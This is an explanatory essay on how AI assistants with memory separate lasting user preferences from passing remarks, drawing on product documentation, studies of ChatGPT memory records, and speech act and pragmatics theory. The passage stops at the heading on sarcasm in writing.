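# When an AI assistant should treat an offhand remark as a lasting preference

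## What happens when an assistant keeps a remark as a preference?

An AI assistant with memory is a chatbot that carries information about its user from one conversation into the next. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini all have such a memory. It spares people from repeating themselves. For example, a vegetarian who has mentioned their diet once should get vegetarian recipes from then on. But people also grumble, joke and mention what they are doing that week, without expecting to hear about it again. A system that turns conversation into notes about the user therefore has to separate lasting preferences from passing remarks, even though the same words can express either. A lasting preference is a wish that the user would still want the assistant to follow in later conversations of the relevant kind, while a passing remark is one that the user did not mean to govern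 later conversations.

### From a remark to a changed answer

Suppose a user asks whether rice contains gluten and gets a 900-word answer. The user replies, "Ugh, I hate long answers." Three weeks later, the user asks how a fixed-rate mortgage works and gets four sentences. Four steps must have taken place for the remark to shorten the second answer.

During capture, the system selects which parts of a conversation to keep and usually rewrites them, so the complaint becomes a sentence such as "User hates long answers". Storage puts that sentence in the user's account as a saved note, which is a statement about the user that the assistant can read in later conversations. During retrieval, the software around the language model adds the note to the text that the model reads before it replies, because the model itself retains nothing between conversations. Application is the step at which the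 note changes an answer, in this case by cutting the mortgage explanation short.

In the earliest version of ChatGPT's memory, the model saved information by sending it to a tool named "bio", and the information then appeared in the model's background text in future conversations. Willison (2024), in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, described this tool, which was in ChatGPT's system prompt, the instructions that the model reads at the start of every conversation. Retrieval has since become more selective. According to OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, the system looks for relevant context when it is likely to improve a response, so a note can be stored for months without affecting an answer.

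Much of the damage in the mortgage example happens at capture. The note "User hates long answers" leaves out the yes-or-no question, the 900 words and the "ugh". If the note had said "User wants brief replies to yes-or-no questions", the assistant would not have cut the mortgage explanation short. Later steps cannot restore the missing details unless the system goes back to the original conversation.

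Besides saved notes, an assistant may use custom instructions and an automatically written profile. The user writes custom instructions in the settings to tell the assistant what it should know and how it should respond, so it is clear that the user meant them to last. The system writes the profile from many conversations and keeps revising it, so a line such as "prefers concise, direct communication" may not come from any single remark that the user could recognise and take back.

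### Six remarks and four questions

Four questions apply to any remark an assistant might keep as a preference: did the speaker mean it, what did they want, for how long, and for which tasks? The last two concern the preference's scope, meaning the tasks, situations and period to which it applies. A system can answer three of the questions correctly and still get the other one wrong. Six remarks show how much the answers vary.

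- (a) "Ugh, I hate long answers", said after a 900-word reply to a yes-or-no question. The annoyance is real. The speaker may want a shorter reply this once, or short replies to simple questions, or brevity everywhere.
- (b) "From now on, use metric units." This is a standing instruction, an explicit request that the speaker means to hold from now on. Only the tasks are in doubt. Does it cover a recipe for a relative in Ohio who owns measuring cups and no scales?
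- (c) "If I see one more spreadsheet I'm throwing this laptop out of the window." The laptop is safe. This looks like venting, which is voicing frustration to express or relieve it with no request for change intended, although the speaker might also be glad to get the next set of figures in another format.
- (d) "I'm off coffee this week." The statement is sincere and comes with its own end date. Whether it asks anything of the assistant depends on whether coffee comes up before Sunday.
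- (e) "lol, talk like a pirate forever". By its grammar this is a standing instruction, and it even names a duration. The "lol" counts against taking the duration seriously. The speaker may well want a pirate for the next reply.
- (f) "I'm hopeless with forms." The speaker describes a trait and requests nothing. It could be an appeal for patience with the form at hand, a modest way of opening the subject, or a true report of a difficulty that comes back with every tax return.

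An assistant can make two kinds of error with any of them. It makes a false save when it stores a lasting preference that the user does not have, and it misses a preference when it fails to store one that the user does have. Reducing one error tends to increase the other, because the assistant sees only the words and their setting, and these can be the same for users who want different things. Suppose a hundred people type remark (a), and sixty of them want shorter answers in general. An assistant that always saves the remark makes forty false saves, while one that never saves it misses sixty preferences. An assistant that waits for a second complaint avoids many of the false saves, but it misses the preferences of those among the sixty who complained once and then put up with long answers. Better evidence about the individual user can reduce both errors at once, which changing the threshold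 for saving cannot do.

Users also notice more easily when an assistant fails to save a preference than when it saves one by mistake, because they have to repeat the missing preference and know why. When an assistant wrongly saves a remark made in a bad mood, the user gets oddly short answers three weeks later and may never connect them with that mood.

### How ChatGPT moved from notes to "dreaming"

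OpenAI has steadily changed ChatGPT to pick up more of what users say. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's own history of the feature, dates the launch of saved memories to April 2024. It says ChatGPT wrote these notes only during a conversation and relied on "strong cues", such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. That description is slightly oversimplified, because even the early system did not depend on a request. When OpenAI announced the test version in February 2024, it told users, in a post Verdict quoted at the time, that they could ask ChatGPT to remember something or "let it pick up details itself".

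In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that works out from many past chats what ChatGPT should know about the user. OpenAI presents it as a way to include context that comes up naturally, without the user asking ChatGPT to remember anything. For about a year the process supplemented the list of saved notes. A much more capable version followed on 4 June 2026, the date of Bonifacic's report *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*, and reached paying users in the United States first. Users of this version can read and correct a memory summary, written in prose under headings such as work and travel. The help page warns that the summary may omit details that ChatGPT can still use. Some users can switch back to the older list.

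Dreaming also rewrites notes as time passes. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over, and ChatGPT stops recommending restaurants there. This is an improvement for remarks like (d), whose wording shows when they stop applying. It helps less with (a), because "I hate long answers" doesn't indicate when the irritation will end.

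OpenAI tests whether the new system carries useful context forward, follows preferences and constraints, and stays current. One preference test checks whether a user who has said "I'm vegetarian" gets vegetarian options when asking for meal ideas. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports that the score on preferences rose from 31.4 to 71.3 percent, and the score on staying current from 52.2 percent in 2025 to 75.1 percent. These are large gains against missed preferences and stale notes, but OpenAI describes no comparable test for remarks wrongly saved as preferences. A system that kept every complaint as a rule could still do well on the vegetarian test. OpenAI's examples of preferences include "don't bring up Stan again", and a test like this doesn't check whether the user would still want that a month later, after making up with Stan.

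### Claude and Gemini

Claude has made a similar change in a different way. It used to summarise conversations after they ended, and a small number of organisations still have a version that refreshes its summary every 24 hours. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* introduced the current design, in which Claude adds topics to memory during the chat without the user having to say "remember this". Users can read, edit and delete each topic. Claude leaves out health, religious beliefs, politics and similar subjects unless the user opts in. Anthropic's help page, *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, lists the kinds of thing Claude remembers, including "communication preferences and working style". Because the list is sorted by subject, remark (a) counts as a communication preference, whatever the speaker meant by it.

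Google's documentation gives more space to explicit requests. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* explains how users can enter facts in the settings or ask Gemini in conversation to save them, as in "Always give me vegetarian recipes." Google's *Customize Gemini in Workspace's responses with your instructions* says that in Gmail, Docs and other Workspace programs, Gemini automatically saves an instruction when the user phrases it as one, such as "From now on, always use short sentences in your responses." Remark (b) fits that pattern almost word for word. Unfortunately, (e) might fit too, if a rule of this sort treated "forever" like "from now on". The Workspace instructions do not carry over to the separate Gemini app, so a user who asks for metric units in Gmail may have to ask again in the app. Gemini can also draw on details and preferences from past chats without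 such a request, through a setting that was on by default when Google introduced it. The privacy page that Google (2026) updated in October also lists a memory summary setting.

### Who starts a save

Company documentation describes how memory is supposed to work, but the best evidence of what ChatGPT actually stored comes from users who gave researchers their own records. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) analysed the ChatGPT histories of 80 people, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had obtained their data under European data protection law. The researchers searched these files for "bio" tool entries and traced each one to the user message just before it. They found 2,050 memory entries from 65 of the 80 people. The conversations that produced these entries contained 22,971 user messages, so even in those conversations about nine messages in ten led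 to no save.

Dash and colleagues searched the users' messages for words that signal a request, such as "remember", "note that", "store", "save", "add to memory" and "forget", to find out whether the user or ChatGPT had started each save. Only 84 entries, or 4%, came from such a request. They conclude that ChatGPT created the other 96% unilaterally.

That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the method supports. Remark (b) contains none of the listed words, so a search for them would count a plain standing instruction as something the system saved on its own initiative. Conversely, a question about how to save a file could be counted as a request because it contains "save". Still, even if the search had missed two requests for every one it found, nearly nine saves in ten would have been made without a request. People may also welcome a save they didn't request. Many who say "I'm vegetarian"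 would be pleased to find that the assistant had noted it.

In a later study of a larger and quite different group of users, *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) found almost the same figure. They examined 7,051 memory updates from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and detected no request behind 95.36% of them. They searched for trigger phrases in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, and included near matches with at least 80% similarity in spelling to allow for typing errors and transliteration. They chose that threshold after checking 200 messages by hand, because a looser one flagged casual questions such as "do you remember the news?" and a stricter one missed obvious typos. The agreement between the two studies makes it unlikely that the result is a quirk of one sample, but both studies look for phrases and cannot recognise a request made in other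 words.

Most of the notes came from something the user had said. Dash and colleagues report that 84% were directly grounded in user context. They measured this by word overlap, the share of a note's words that also appear in the user's history, which includes earlier saved notes. When a note is compared with only the message that triggered it, the overlap falls to 47%. The researchers also had a language model judge each note against the full history. It rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. In one weakly supported case, the user wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana" and the saved note was "User likes Nirvana."

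Grounding, however, concerns whether the user said something, so a false save can pass that check. "User hates long answers" nearly repeats remark (a). Dash and colleagues offer some evidence that ChatGPT favours durable information. Among the notes about a person's state of mind, desires and intentions far outnumbered emotions and perceptions. But their category of desires includes any preference or wish, however brief, so it would include the complaint about long answers. Zaman and Hoque give examples that point the other way. Questions about a current illness became notes such as "User experiences a persistent dry cough", in the present tense and with no end date. They do not report how often this happened.

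Both studies describe the older saved notes. Zaman and Hoque's data date from February 2026, when the first version of dreaming was already running alongside those notes, but the "bio" entries record only the notes. The percentages therefore do not apply to the system that most users now have. When a background process draws on many chats, there is often no single triggering message to check for a request. OpenAI built dreaming to make memory depend less on requests, so the share of remembered material that users asked for is probably no higher than before, though neither study measured it. The count would be hard to repeat because, as far as Zaman and Hoque could tell, the files that users can now export from ChatGPT no longer contain the memory entries.

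## What is a person doing when they say "I hate long answers"?

People make requests in many wordings besides "remember this", and much of what they say isn't a request. Philosophers of language study these differences in the theory of speech acts, which starts from the idea that speaking is a way of acting. A person can promise, warn, apologise or complain by saying something, and two people can do different things with the same sentence.

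### What the speaker says, does and brings about

In his 1955 Harvard lectures, published as *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin separates three acts that a speaker usually performs together. The locutionary act is uttering words with a particular sense and reference. The illocutionary act is what the speaker does in uttering them, such as warning, ordering or asking, and it gives the utterance its force. The perlocutionary act is what the speaker brings about by uttering them, such as persuading or alarming someone. In one of Austin's examples, a man says "You can't do that". In saying it he protests, and by saying it he may stop the other person or merely annoy them.

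The locution of remark (a), "Ugh, I hate long answers", is a report that the speaker dislikes replies above some length. The remark might have the force of a complaint, a request or both. Its effects might include an apology, a shorter reply and a saved note. Austin points out that speakers often produce effects they did not intend. A saved note can be one of them, since the assistant may store a rule when the user was only complaining.

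An illocutionary act also needs what Austin calls uptake, which means that the audience has to understand both the meaning of the words and their force. A speaker has not warned someone who doesn't hear the words or doesn't take them as a warning. Many acts also invite a response, as an order invites obedience, but Austin counts the response as a further act by someone else. An assistant that takes (a) as a complaint has given it uptake, and the response it most obviously invites is a shorter reply. Neither requires the assistant to keep a record between conversations, but complying with remark (b), "From now on, use metric units", does.

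Austin also saw that the wording of a remark often leaves its force unclear. "There is a bull in the field" may be a warning or a description of the scenery, and sometimes the circumstances don't show which. The listener is then free not to take it as a warning. Speakers can remove the doubt with a phrase that names the act, such as "I order you to" or "I promise". A user could do this by typing "I'm asking you to keep your answers short from now on".

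Austin called jokes, acting and poetry "parasitic" on the ordinary use of language and set them aside. A listener may understand both the meaning and the force of "Go and catch a falling star" without knowing whether the speaker expects anyone to do anything. The same is true of the request in (e) to talk like a pirate forever. Austin also excluded swearing to relieve one's feelings from illocutionary acts, because there is no phrase like "I promise" for it, and the "ugh" in (a) probably belongs with such swearing. These remarks place jokes and outbursts in the theory without explaining how a listener recognises them.

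### Searle's five classes

Austin sorted speech acts into five groups but said he was unhappy with the result. The American philosopher John Searle, in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (1975), objected that Austin had sorted English verbs instead of acts, and on no consistent principle. Searle classified acts mainly by their purpose and by the state of mind the speaker expresses. That state of mind is the act's sincerity condition. A speaker who lacks it still performs the act, but insincerely, as when someone apologises without regret.

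| Class | Purpose | Sincerity condition | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representatives | To commit the speaker to something's being true | Belief | Stating, predicting, complaining |
| Directives | To get the hearer to do something | Want or wish | Requesting, ordering, inviting |
| Commissives | To commit the speaker to a future action | Intention | Promising, vowing |
| Expressives | To express a feeling about something the speaker takes for granted | The feeling in question, such as regret | Apologising, thanking, deploring |
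| Declarations | To make something so by declaring it | None, except that verdicts require belief | Resigning, appointing, declaring war |

Remark (b) is a directive because the speaker wants the assistant to do something, and "from now on" extends the request to later answers. Remark (d), "I'm off coffee this week", is a representative by Searle's simplest test, since it can be called true or false. It may also be a commissive if the speaker is making a resolution and wants a witness. Remark (f), "I'm hopeless with forms", is also a representative because it describes a trait, although someone who says it after sending back a badly completed form may also be apologising.

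Remark (a), "I hate long answers," is harder to classify because the speaker could be complaining, which Searle lists among the representatives, or deploring, which he lists among the expressives. Neither is a directive, so taken literally, only the speaker of (b) among these four remarks is asking the assistant for anything.

The classes matter for memory because they differ in what Searle calls direction of fit. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, a man goes round a supermarket with a shopping list from his wife while a detective follows him and writes down everything he takes. At the end the two lists are identical. But if both say bacon and the man took pork chops, the detective can correct his mistake by changing the word. The shopper cannot, because his purchases were supposed to match his list.

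A saved note can work like either list. "User dislikes long answers" is a description, and the assistant should revise it if the user turns out to enjoy detail. "Keep answers short" is an instruction, and an assistant that writes at length has not followed it. The assistant can take the description directly from remark (a), but it has to infer a request to get the instruction.

### From a dislike to a request

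People often make requests indirectly. Searle's *Indirect speech acts*, also from 1975, deals with cases in which a speaker means more than the sentence does. The usual example is "Can you pass the salt?", which is literally a question about ability. Clark's *Responding to Indirect Speech Acts* (1979) gives an example closer to remark (a). Someone at dinner says "This soup needs salt", and by asserting this also asks a neighbour to pass the salt.

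Searle argues that hearers recognize an indirect request through the conditions that any request has to meet. A text from the University of Mosul (2025) lists four: the hearer must be able to do the thing, the speaker must want it done, the sentence must concern a future act of the hearer, and the utterance must count as an attempt to get the hearer to do it. A speaker can hint at a request by mentioning one of these conditions. Someone who says "Can you pass the salt?" mentions the hearer's ability, while someone who says "I hate long answers" comes close to mentioning what they want.

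Applied to remark (a), the hearer's reasoning runs roughly as follows.

1. The user has stated a dislike of long answers.
2. The user is presumably cooperating in the conversation, so the statement should be relevant to it.
3. The assistant has just given 900 words in reply to a yes-or-no question. The user is unlikely to be offering a piece of autobiography for its own sake.
4. Someone who dislikes long answers, and has just received one, probably wants a shorter one. That is the sincerity condition of a request.
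5. The assistant is able to write a shorter answer, so the condition about ability holds too.
6. Unless the remark has some other likely point, such as letting off steam, the user is probably asking for a shorter answer.

"I hate long answers" states a dislike and, through it, requests shorter answers. Clark observes that when one meaning conveys another in this way, a cooperative reply must at least deal with the last meaning in the chain. "I'm sorry you dislike long answers" would acknowledge the statement but ignore the request. The assistant can meet the request by answering a question about whether rice contains gluten with "No, it doesn't."

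This reasoning supports shortening only the present answer. The assistant looked beyond the literal statement because the statement alone would have had little point in the conversation, and reading it as a request for a shorter answer now gives it enough of a point. To read it as a request about all future answers, the assistant must also assume that the user would object equally to length in other kinds of answer, expects the assistant to remember, and wants it to shorten them without being asked again. Nothing in the exchange about rice supports the first assumption, and many users may not have thought about the other two. "Long answers" is a general phrase, so the user has stated a general dislike, but it doesn't follow that the request is equally general. A diner who says "I hate cold soup" wants the waiter to take back this bowl, and would be surprised to learn that the restaurant had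 recorded the remark for future visits.

### An instruction commits the speaker

"Keep your answers short" and "I want short answers" both convey a wish, but the first carries more weight. The linguists Condoravdi and Lauer, in *Imperatives* (2012), attribute this to the difference between having a desire and settling on one.

Condoravdi and Lauer hold that people's preferences have many sources, including desires, moral codes and obligations, and that these can conflict. A person can want rain tomorrow so that someone cancels a picnic, and also want dry weather for a hike. To act, the person must combine these preferences into one consistent ranking, which Condoravdi and Lauer call an effective preference structure. When two preferences in this structure cannot both come true, one has to rank below the other, so the top-ranked preferences are always compatible. Uttering an imperative with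 content *p* publicly commits the speaker to act as though *p* were one of these top-ranked preferences, which they write as PEP<sub>w</sub>(Sp, *p*) for a speaker Sp in a situation *w*.

They support this with two contrasts. "I want it to rain, but I also don't want it to rain" makes sense as a report of mixed feelings, but "Please rain! Please don't rain!" sounds like someone changing their mind. A listener can answer "I want you to give me an aspirin" with "No, you don't, you're lying", because a report can be false. The same reply to "Give me an aspirin!" makes no sense, because uttering the imperative creates the commitment.

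Remark (a) is like the report. A user can hate long answers and still want a full account of how a fixed-rate mortgage works, because the second wish may outrank the first. A user who says "Keep all your answers short" has already ranked them, at least officially. If the same user later says "Explain this mortgage in full", Condoravdi and Lauer would treat the new imperative as a partial retraction of the old one or as a further specification, even if a long time separates the two. Their example is a parent who says "Stay inside all day!" and then "Okay, go outside and play in the afternoon!" Their account does not settle which of the two has happened, and the difference matters to an assistant because the old instruction no longer holds in full after a retraction, while a specification only makes its limits clearer.

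Imperative form is not a reliable sign of an instruction, either. "Get well soon!" expresses a wish that the hearer cannot carry out, and "Have a cookie" is an offer. A user who says "Okay, use bullet points if you like" is giving permission, so an assistant would be wrong to record "User wants bullet points." The form also doesn't show how long an instruction is meant to last, which depends on the rest of the sentence. "Give me that in metric" and remark (b) are both instructions, but one reply is enough to satisfy the first.

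### How long, and for which answers?

Linguists distinguish predicates that describe a lasting characteristic from those that describe a passing state. Greg Carlson called them individual-level and stage-level predicates in his 1977 dissertation. "Knows French" and "is tall" are individual-level, while "is hungry" and "is available" are stage-level. In a 1995 essay, Angelika Kratzer pointed out that "When Mary speaks French, she speaks it well" is fine, but "When Mary knows French, she knows it well" is odd. She argued that only stage-level predicates have a place in their meaning for a particular time and location, so "when" can pick out different occasions of speaking French but not of knowing it.

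In English, the simple present of an action verb usually describes a habit, as in "I don't drink coffee". The sentence can be true of someone who made an exception for an espresso in March. "I'm off coffee this week" describes a state with an end date. "No coffee for me, thanks" has no verb and turns down one offer. A host shouldn't pour coffee in any of these cases, but only the first remark helps much in planning breakfast for a visit next year.

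English treats "hate", like "know", as a lasting state, which may be one reason remark (a) looks so much like a preference when someone writes it down. But the grammar is weaker evidence here than it is with coffee. A person who is avoiding coffee for the moment can say "I'm not drinking coffee", so choosing "I don't drink coffee" suggests a lasting habit. Few people would say "I'm hating long answers", so someone whose dislike will pass within hours will probably use the same tense as someone who has felt it for twenty years.

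Some words in a remark limit the period of a preference and others limit the tasks it covers, as variations on remark (a) show.

| Wording | Period | Answers covered |
|---|---|---|
| "That answer was too long." | Already past | That one |
| "No long answers today, please." | Until the end of the day | All, apparently |
| "I hate long answers to yes-or-no questions." | No stated end | Answers to yes-or-no questions |
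| "I hate long answers." | No stated end | Not specified |
| "From now on, keep recipes short." | From now, with no stated end | Recipes |

Tense and time expressions such as "today", "this week" and "from now on" help show what period the remark covers. The object of the complaint helps show which answers the speaker means. "This answer" refers to a single reply, while "long answers" refers to a whole kind without identifying which ones caused the trouble. "Always" is easy to misread because it sounds like a word about duration but usually means "on every occasion of this sort". "Always use metric units in recipes" applies to every recipe but not to road distances. In remark (b), "from now on" shows when the instruction starts and that it should continue, but no word in the remark limits the tasks it applies to.

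### One sentence, several forces

One objection to this sorting is that a single remark can fit several classes. Clark shows how a parent who asks "Haven't you forgotten to clean your room?" can be asking a question, asserting that the child has forgotten, expressing a wish, making a request and scolding, all at once. Sentence form does little to narrow the possibilities. A Stanford University course handout lists declarative sentences that serve as an assertion, a question, a suggestion, an invitation and a threat ("It would be a shame if something happened to your store"). Some philosophers even deny that an indirect request is a second act. They hold that "Can you pass the salt?" is only a question, and that helpful people respond to it by passing the salt.

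Clark measured how much listeners vary. In five experiments, a caller telephoned 950 shops and other businesses around San Francisco and asked each one question. In the first experiment, 30 merchants heard "Could you tell me what time you close tonight?" None of them answered the literal question with a "yes" before giving the time. Another 30 heard "Do you close before seven tonight?" Of these, 13% answered only yes or no, 57% answered and then gave the closing time, and 27% gave only the time. Some merchants therefore took the same words, from the same caller in much the same setting, as a plain question, while most took them as a request for the closing time.

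Clark's explanation is that "Could you tell me" is a conventional way of making a request and states exactly what the caller wants, so the merchant has little to work out. Merchants also hesitated more with the less conventional wordings. They asked for a repeat, checked what the caller meant or repeated part of the question to themselves in 14% of calls with "Do you close before seven tonight?" and 17% with "I was wondering whether you close before seven tonight?" but never with the other three wordings.

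Clark tested polite questions, not complaints, so these percentages do not carry over to remark (a). But "I hate long answers" is a less conventional way to make a request than either of the wordings that made merchants hesitate, and it names the desired action less clearly, so listeners would probably disagree about it at least as much. The merchants also only had to decide what the caller wanted to know about that evening, not whether to start every later call by announcing the closing time.

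The objection therefore shows that we can't identify a single force from a remark's wording. It is weaker against a more modest use of the classes, which is to ask separately whether a remark calls for a response now and whether it gives a reason to remember anything.

### Responding now and remembering

An assistant can decide how to write its next reply without knowing whether "I hate long answers" was a request or only a grumble. Condoravdi and Lauer describe a rule they call cooperation by default: if you don't care either way about something, and you know that another person wants it, act as though you want it too. They use the rule to explain why strangers give directions, but it also fits an assistant that has no stake in the length of its answers. Such an assistant should shorten its next reply in either case. If it has misunderstood, the user can ask for more detail straight away.

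An assistant can have two kinds of reason to remember a remark. The user may have given an instruction that covers later conversations, as in (b), or may have revealed a fact that makes a lasting preference likely. Austin notes that any act lets other people draw conclusions about the person who performs it. Someone who throws a tomato at a political meeting shows that they object, and probably leads the audience to assume that they hold certain political beliefs, without having stated any. Similarly, a user who says "I don't drink coffee" in a story about a bad date isn't requesting anything, but the remark is a good reason to leave coffee out of next month's breakfast menu. "No coffee for me, thanks" is a request to act on now, but it is poor evidence of what the user will want next month.

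The case for responding to remark (a) is strong, and the grounds for remembering it are of the second kind. Suppose again that sixty of every hundred people who type it want shorter answers in general, but perhaps only twenty of those sixty meant to ask for them. An assistant that looks only for instructions will miss the other forty, while one that treats every complaint as an instruction will impose a rule on eighty people who never gave one. The remark can still count as evidence about all hundred if the assistant stores it that way. When one of them later asks for a detailed explanation of a mortgage, the assistant can then revise its description of what that person likes. If it had stored an instruction, it would have to look for an exception to a rule that the person may never have made.

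## How can a listener tell a joke, an exaggeration or venting from a wish?

Someone who says "I hate long answers" is at least annoyed by long answers. Remark (c), "If I see one more spreadsheet I'm throwing this laptop out of the window", is harder to use as evidence of a preference because the speaker doesn't mean it literally. Most listeners still work out roughly what the speaker means, without noticing the effort.

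### When a remark is obviously false

The British philosopher Paul Grice gave the standard account of how listeners work out what a speaker means in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). Conversation is usually a joint effort, so listeners assume that each speaker contributes what the conversation needs at that point. Grice called this the cooperative principle and divided it into four sets of maxims. Listeners assume that speakers say as much as is needed and no more (quantity), don't say what they believe to be false or have no evidence for (quality), are relevant (relation) and are clear (manner). For example, a driver who has run out of petrol and hears "There's a petrol station round the corner" concludes that the station is open, since the remark would otherwise be useless. Grice called a conclusion of this kind an implicature.

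Grice called it flouting when a speaker breaks a maxim too openly for the listener to mistake it for error or deceit. In one of his examples, someone says "He was a little intoxicated" about a man who has smashed all the furniture. For remark (c), the listener reasons roughly as follows.

1. The speaker has announced that one more spreadsheet will cost them a laptop.
2. Hardly anyone would do that, and the speaker knows that the listener knows it. The speaker is therefore not trying to deceive anyone.
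3. The speaker seems to be cooperating otherwise, so they probably want to convey something else, related to the words.
4. A person who really would destroy a laptop over a spreadsheet would be desperate. The speaker is probably fed up.

A listener who can tell that the speaker is fed up may still not know why. The speaker may be tired of this workbook, tired of spreadsheets in general, or just tired. Grice explains why the listener starts looking for another meaning, but he gives only loose guidance on which one to settle on.

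Speakers can also cancel an implicature without contradicting themselves. "One more spreadsheet and this laptop goes out of the window. No, I like them really, it's been a long day" makes sense, whereas "Use metric units from now on, but I'm not asking you to" is a contradiction. An assistant that stores an implicature is therefore storing something the speaker could have withdrawn in a few words if they had known it would be saved.

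### Echo or pretence?

Grice thought that an ironic speaker says one thing and means the opposite. This explains "Lovely weather" said in a downpour, but it doesn't fit remark (e), "lol, talk like a pirate forever", very well, because the user doesn't mean that the assistant should never talk like a pirate.

In 1981 Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson proposed that ironic speakers echo a thought or remark they attribute to someone else or to people in general, and show what they think of it. Someone who says "Lovely weather" in the rain echoes the forecast, or the hopes of whoever planned the picnic. A user who receives 900 words about rice and types "Oh good, an essay" echoes the idea that anyone would welcome one. To understand the remark, the listener has to recognise the echoed idea and see that the speaker rejects it.

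Herbert Clark and Richard Gerrig argued in 1984 that irony is a kind of pretence. The speaker plays a foolish or ignorant person talking to an audience that would believe them, and expects the real audience to see through the act. Clark and Gerrig pointed to Jonathan Swift's *A Modest Proposal*, the 1729 essay that recommends selling the children of the Irish poor as food. Nobody had suggested this, so it is hard to say whom Swift was echoing, which is a problem for the echoic account of irony. A defender of that account can reply that an echo need not repeat anyone's words, and that Swift was echoing the cold way people of his time discussed the poor.

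Both accounts can explain the pirate remark. The user may be echoing the grand standing orders people give assistants, to make fun of the word "forever". Or the user may be playing someone who always needs pirate speech. The pretence account fits slightly better because it leaves room for the assistant to join in. An adult who buys an invisible ice cream from a child knows it is pretend and plays along, and an assistant that fills its reply with "arr" does the same. The game ends with the conversation, so saving a preference for pirate speech would bring it into unrelated conversations, such as a tax question next month.

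Neither account gives a test for recognizing a joke. The listener needs some idea of what the speaker could seriously want, and a friend has a much better idea of this than a stranger. Even a request that sounds like a joke, such as asking an assistant to talk like a pirate forever, can be sincere.

### A model of exaggeration

A listener who rejects the literal meaning of a remark still has to choose among the other possible meanings and decide how sure to be. In *Nonliteral understanding of number words*, Kao, Wu and colleagues (2014) modeled that choice mathematically, using remarks such as "The electric kettle cost 1,000 dollars."

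Kao and colleagues' model is a rational speech act model, in which a listener reasons about a speaker who is reasoning about a listener. Earlier versions could not produce exaggeration, because a speaker who wants to inform people would never choose a sentence that contradicts what they mean. To allow for it, Kao and colleagues gave each meaning two parts, the actual price *s* and the speaker's feeling *a*, which is whether the speaker thinks the price is too high. They also gave the speaker a goal *g*, which could be to convey the price, the feeling or both.

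The calculation starts with an imaginary literal listener, who believes whatever price *u* the speaker states and guesses the feeling from it:

L<sub>0</sub>(*s*, *a* | *u*) = P<sub>A</sub>(*a* | *s*) if *s* = *u*, and 0 otherwise.

Here P<sub>A</sub>(*a* | *s*) is the probability that someone who paid *s* has the feeling *a*. The speaker prefers sentences that would give this literal listener the right idea about whatever the goal covers, and doesn't care about the rest:

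S<sub>1</sub>(*u* | *s*, *a*, *g*) ∝ Σ<sub>*s′*, *a′*</sub> δ<sub>*g*(*s*, *a*) = *g*(*s′*, *a′*)</sub> L<sub>0</sub>(*s′*, *a′* | *u*) · *e*<sup>−C(*u*)</sup>

The δ equals 1 when the listener's idea matches the speaker's on the points that the goal covers, and 0 when it doesn't. C(*u*) is the effort of saying *u*, which is greater for a fussy number like 1,001 than for 1,000. The real listener then works backwards from the sentence, adding up over the goals that the speaker might have had:

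L<sub>1</sub>(*s*, *a* | *u*) ∝ Σ<sub>*g*</sub> P<sub>S</sub>(*s*) P<sub>A</sub>(*a* | *s*) P<sub>G</sub>(*g*) S<sub>1</sub>(*u* | *s*, *a*, *g*)

P<sub>S</sub> is the listener's knowledge of what such things cost, and P<sub>G</sub> treats all goals as equally likely. Suppose a buyer is indignant about a 50-dollar kettle and only wants to show it. Saying "a thousand dollars" achieves this, because a literal listener who believed it would rightly conclude that the buyer was indignant. The real listener knows that kettles don't cost that much, so they reject the stated price but still infer that the buyer is indignant.

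To test the model, Kao and colleagues first asked 30 people how likely various prices were for kettles, watches and laptops, and another 30 how likely a buyer was to find each price too high. In the first main experiment, 120 people read short scenes in which a buyer states a price, and rated what the item had really cost. Their ratings correlated with the model's predictions at 0.968, where 1 is perfect agreement. People more readily treated a price as an exaggeration when it was less plausible for the item. When the researchers removed the speaker's choice of goals from the model, it interpreted "1,000 dollars" entirely literally.

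In the second experiment, 160 people learned the true price as well as the stated one. They thought a buyer who exaggerated was more likely to be upset about the price than a buyer who had paid the same amount and reported it accurately. The correlation with the model was lower, at 0.775, although people's ratings were also noisier.

The researchers tuned two of the model's settings to the same ratings it was predicting in the first experiment, so the 0.968 somewhat overstates the model's accuracy. The scenes were also unusually simple, since each buyer was answering a friend who had asked whether the item was expensive. Still, the experiments support the central idea that people can understand the feeling behind an exaggeration without taking its claim literally.

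### What the threat to the laptop reveals

The same reasoning applies to remark (c), with a lasting aversion to spreadsheets in place of the price. The following numbers are invented, and the speaker is simpler than the one in the model. Suppose that 2% of users have a lasting aversion to spreadsheets, and that 90% of those users and 30% of everyone else are currently upset. Half of all users want to state a wish and half want to show a feeling, whatever their views on spreadsheets. Users who want to state a wish make the remark if they have the aversion, and users who want to show a feeling make it if they are upset.

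| Users | Number in 10,000 | Number who say the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting aversion, upset | 180 | 180 |
| Lasting aversion, not upset | 20 | 10 |
| No aversion, upset | 2,940 | 1,470 |
| No aversion, not upset | 6,860 | 0 |

All users in the first row make the remark, whichever of the two goals they have. Users in the second and third rows make it under only one goal, so half of them do. That makes 1,660 speakers, of whom 1,650 are upset and 190 have a lasting aversion. The listener should be about 99% sure that the speaker is upset, but only about 11% sure that the speaker has a lasting aversion.

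A listener who forgot that people sometimes just want to show a feeling would conclude that every speaker had the aversion they expressed. Kao and colleagues' model made this error when it could not choose among possible goals for the speaker.

The 11% depends heavily on the starting figures. If 20% of users had a lasting aversion instead of 2%, the same sentence would make an aversion about 61% likely. What happened just before a remark can also matter as much as its wording. If the starting figure is still 2% but the program has just crashed and lost an afternoon's work, so that 90% of all users are upset, the likelihood falls to about 4%, because the crash can explain the outburst without any aversion.

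### Sarcasm in writing

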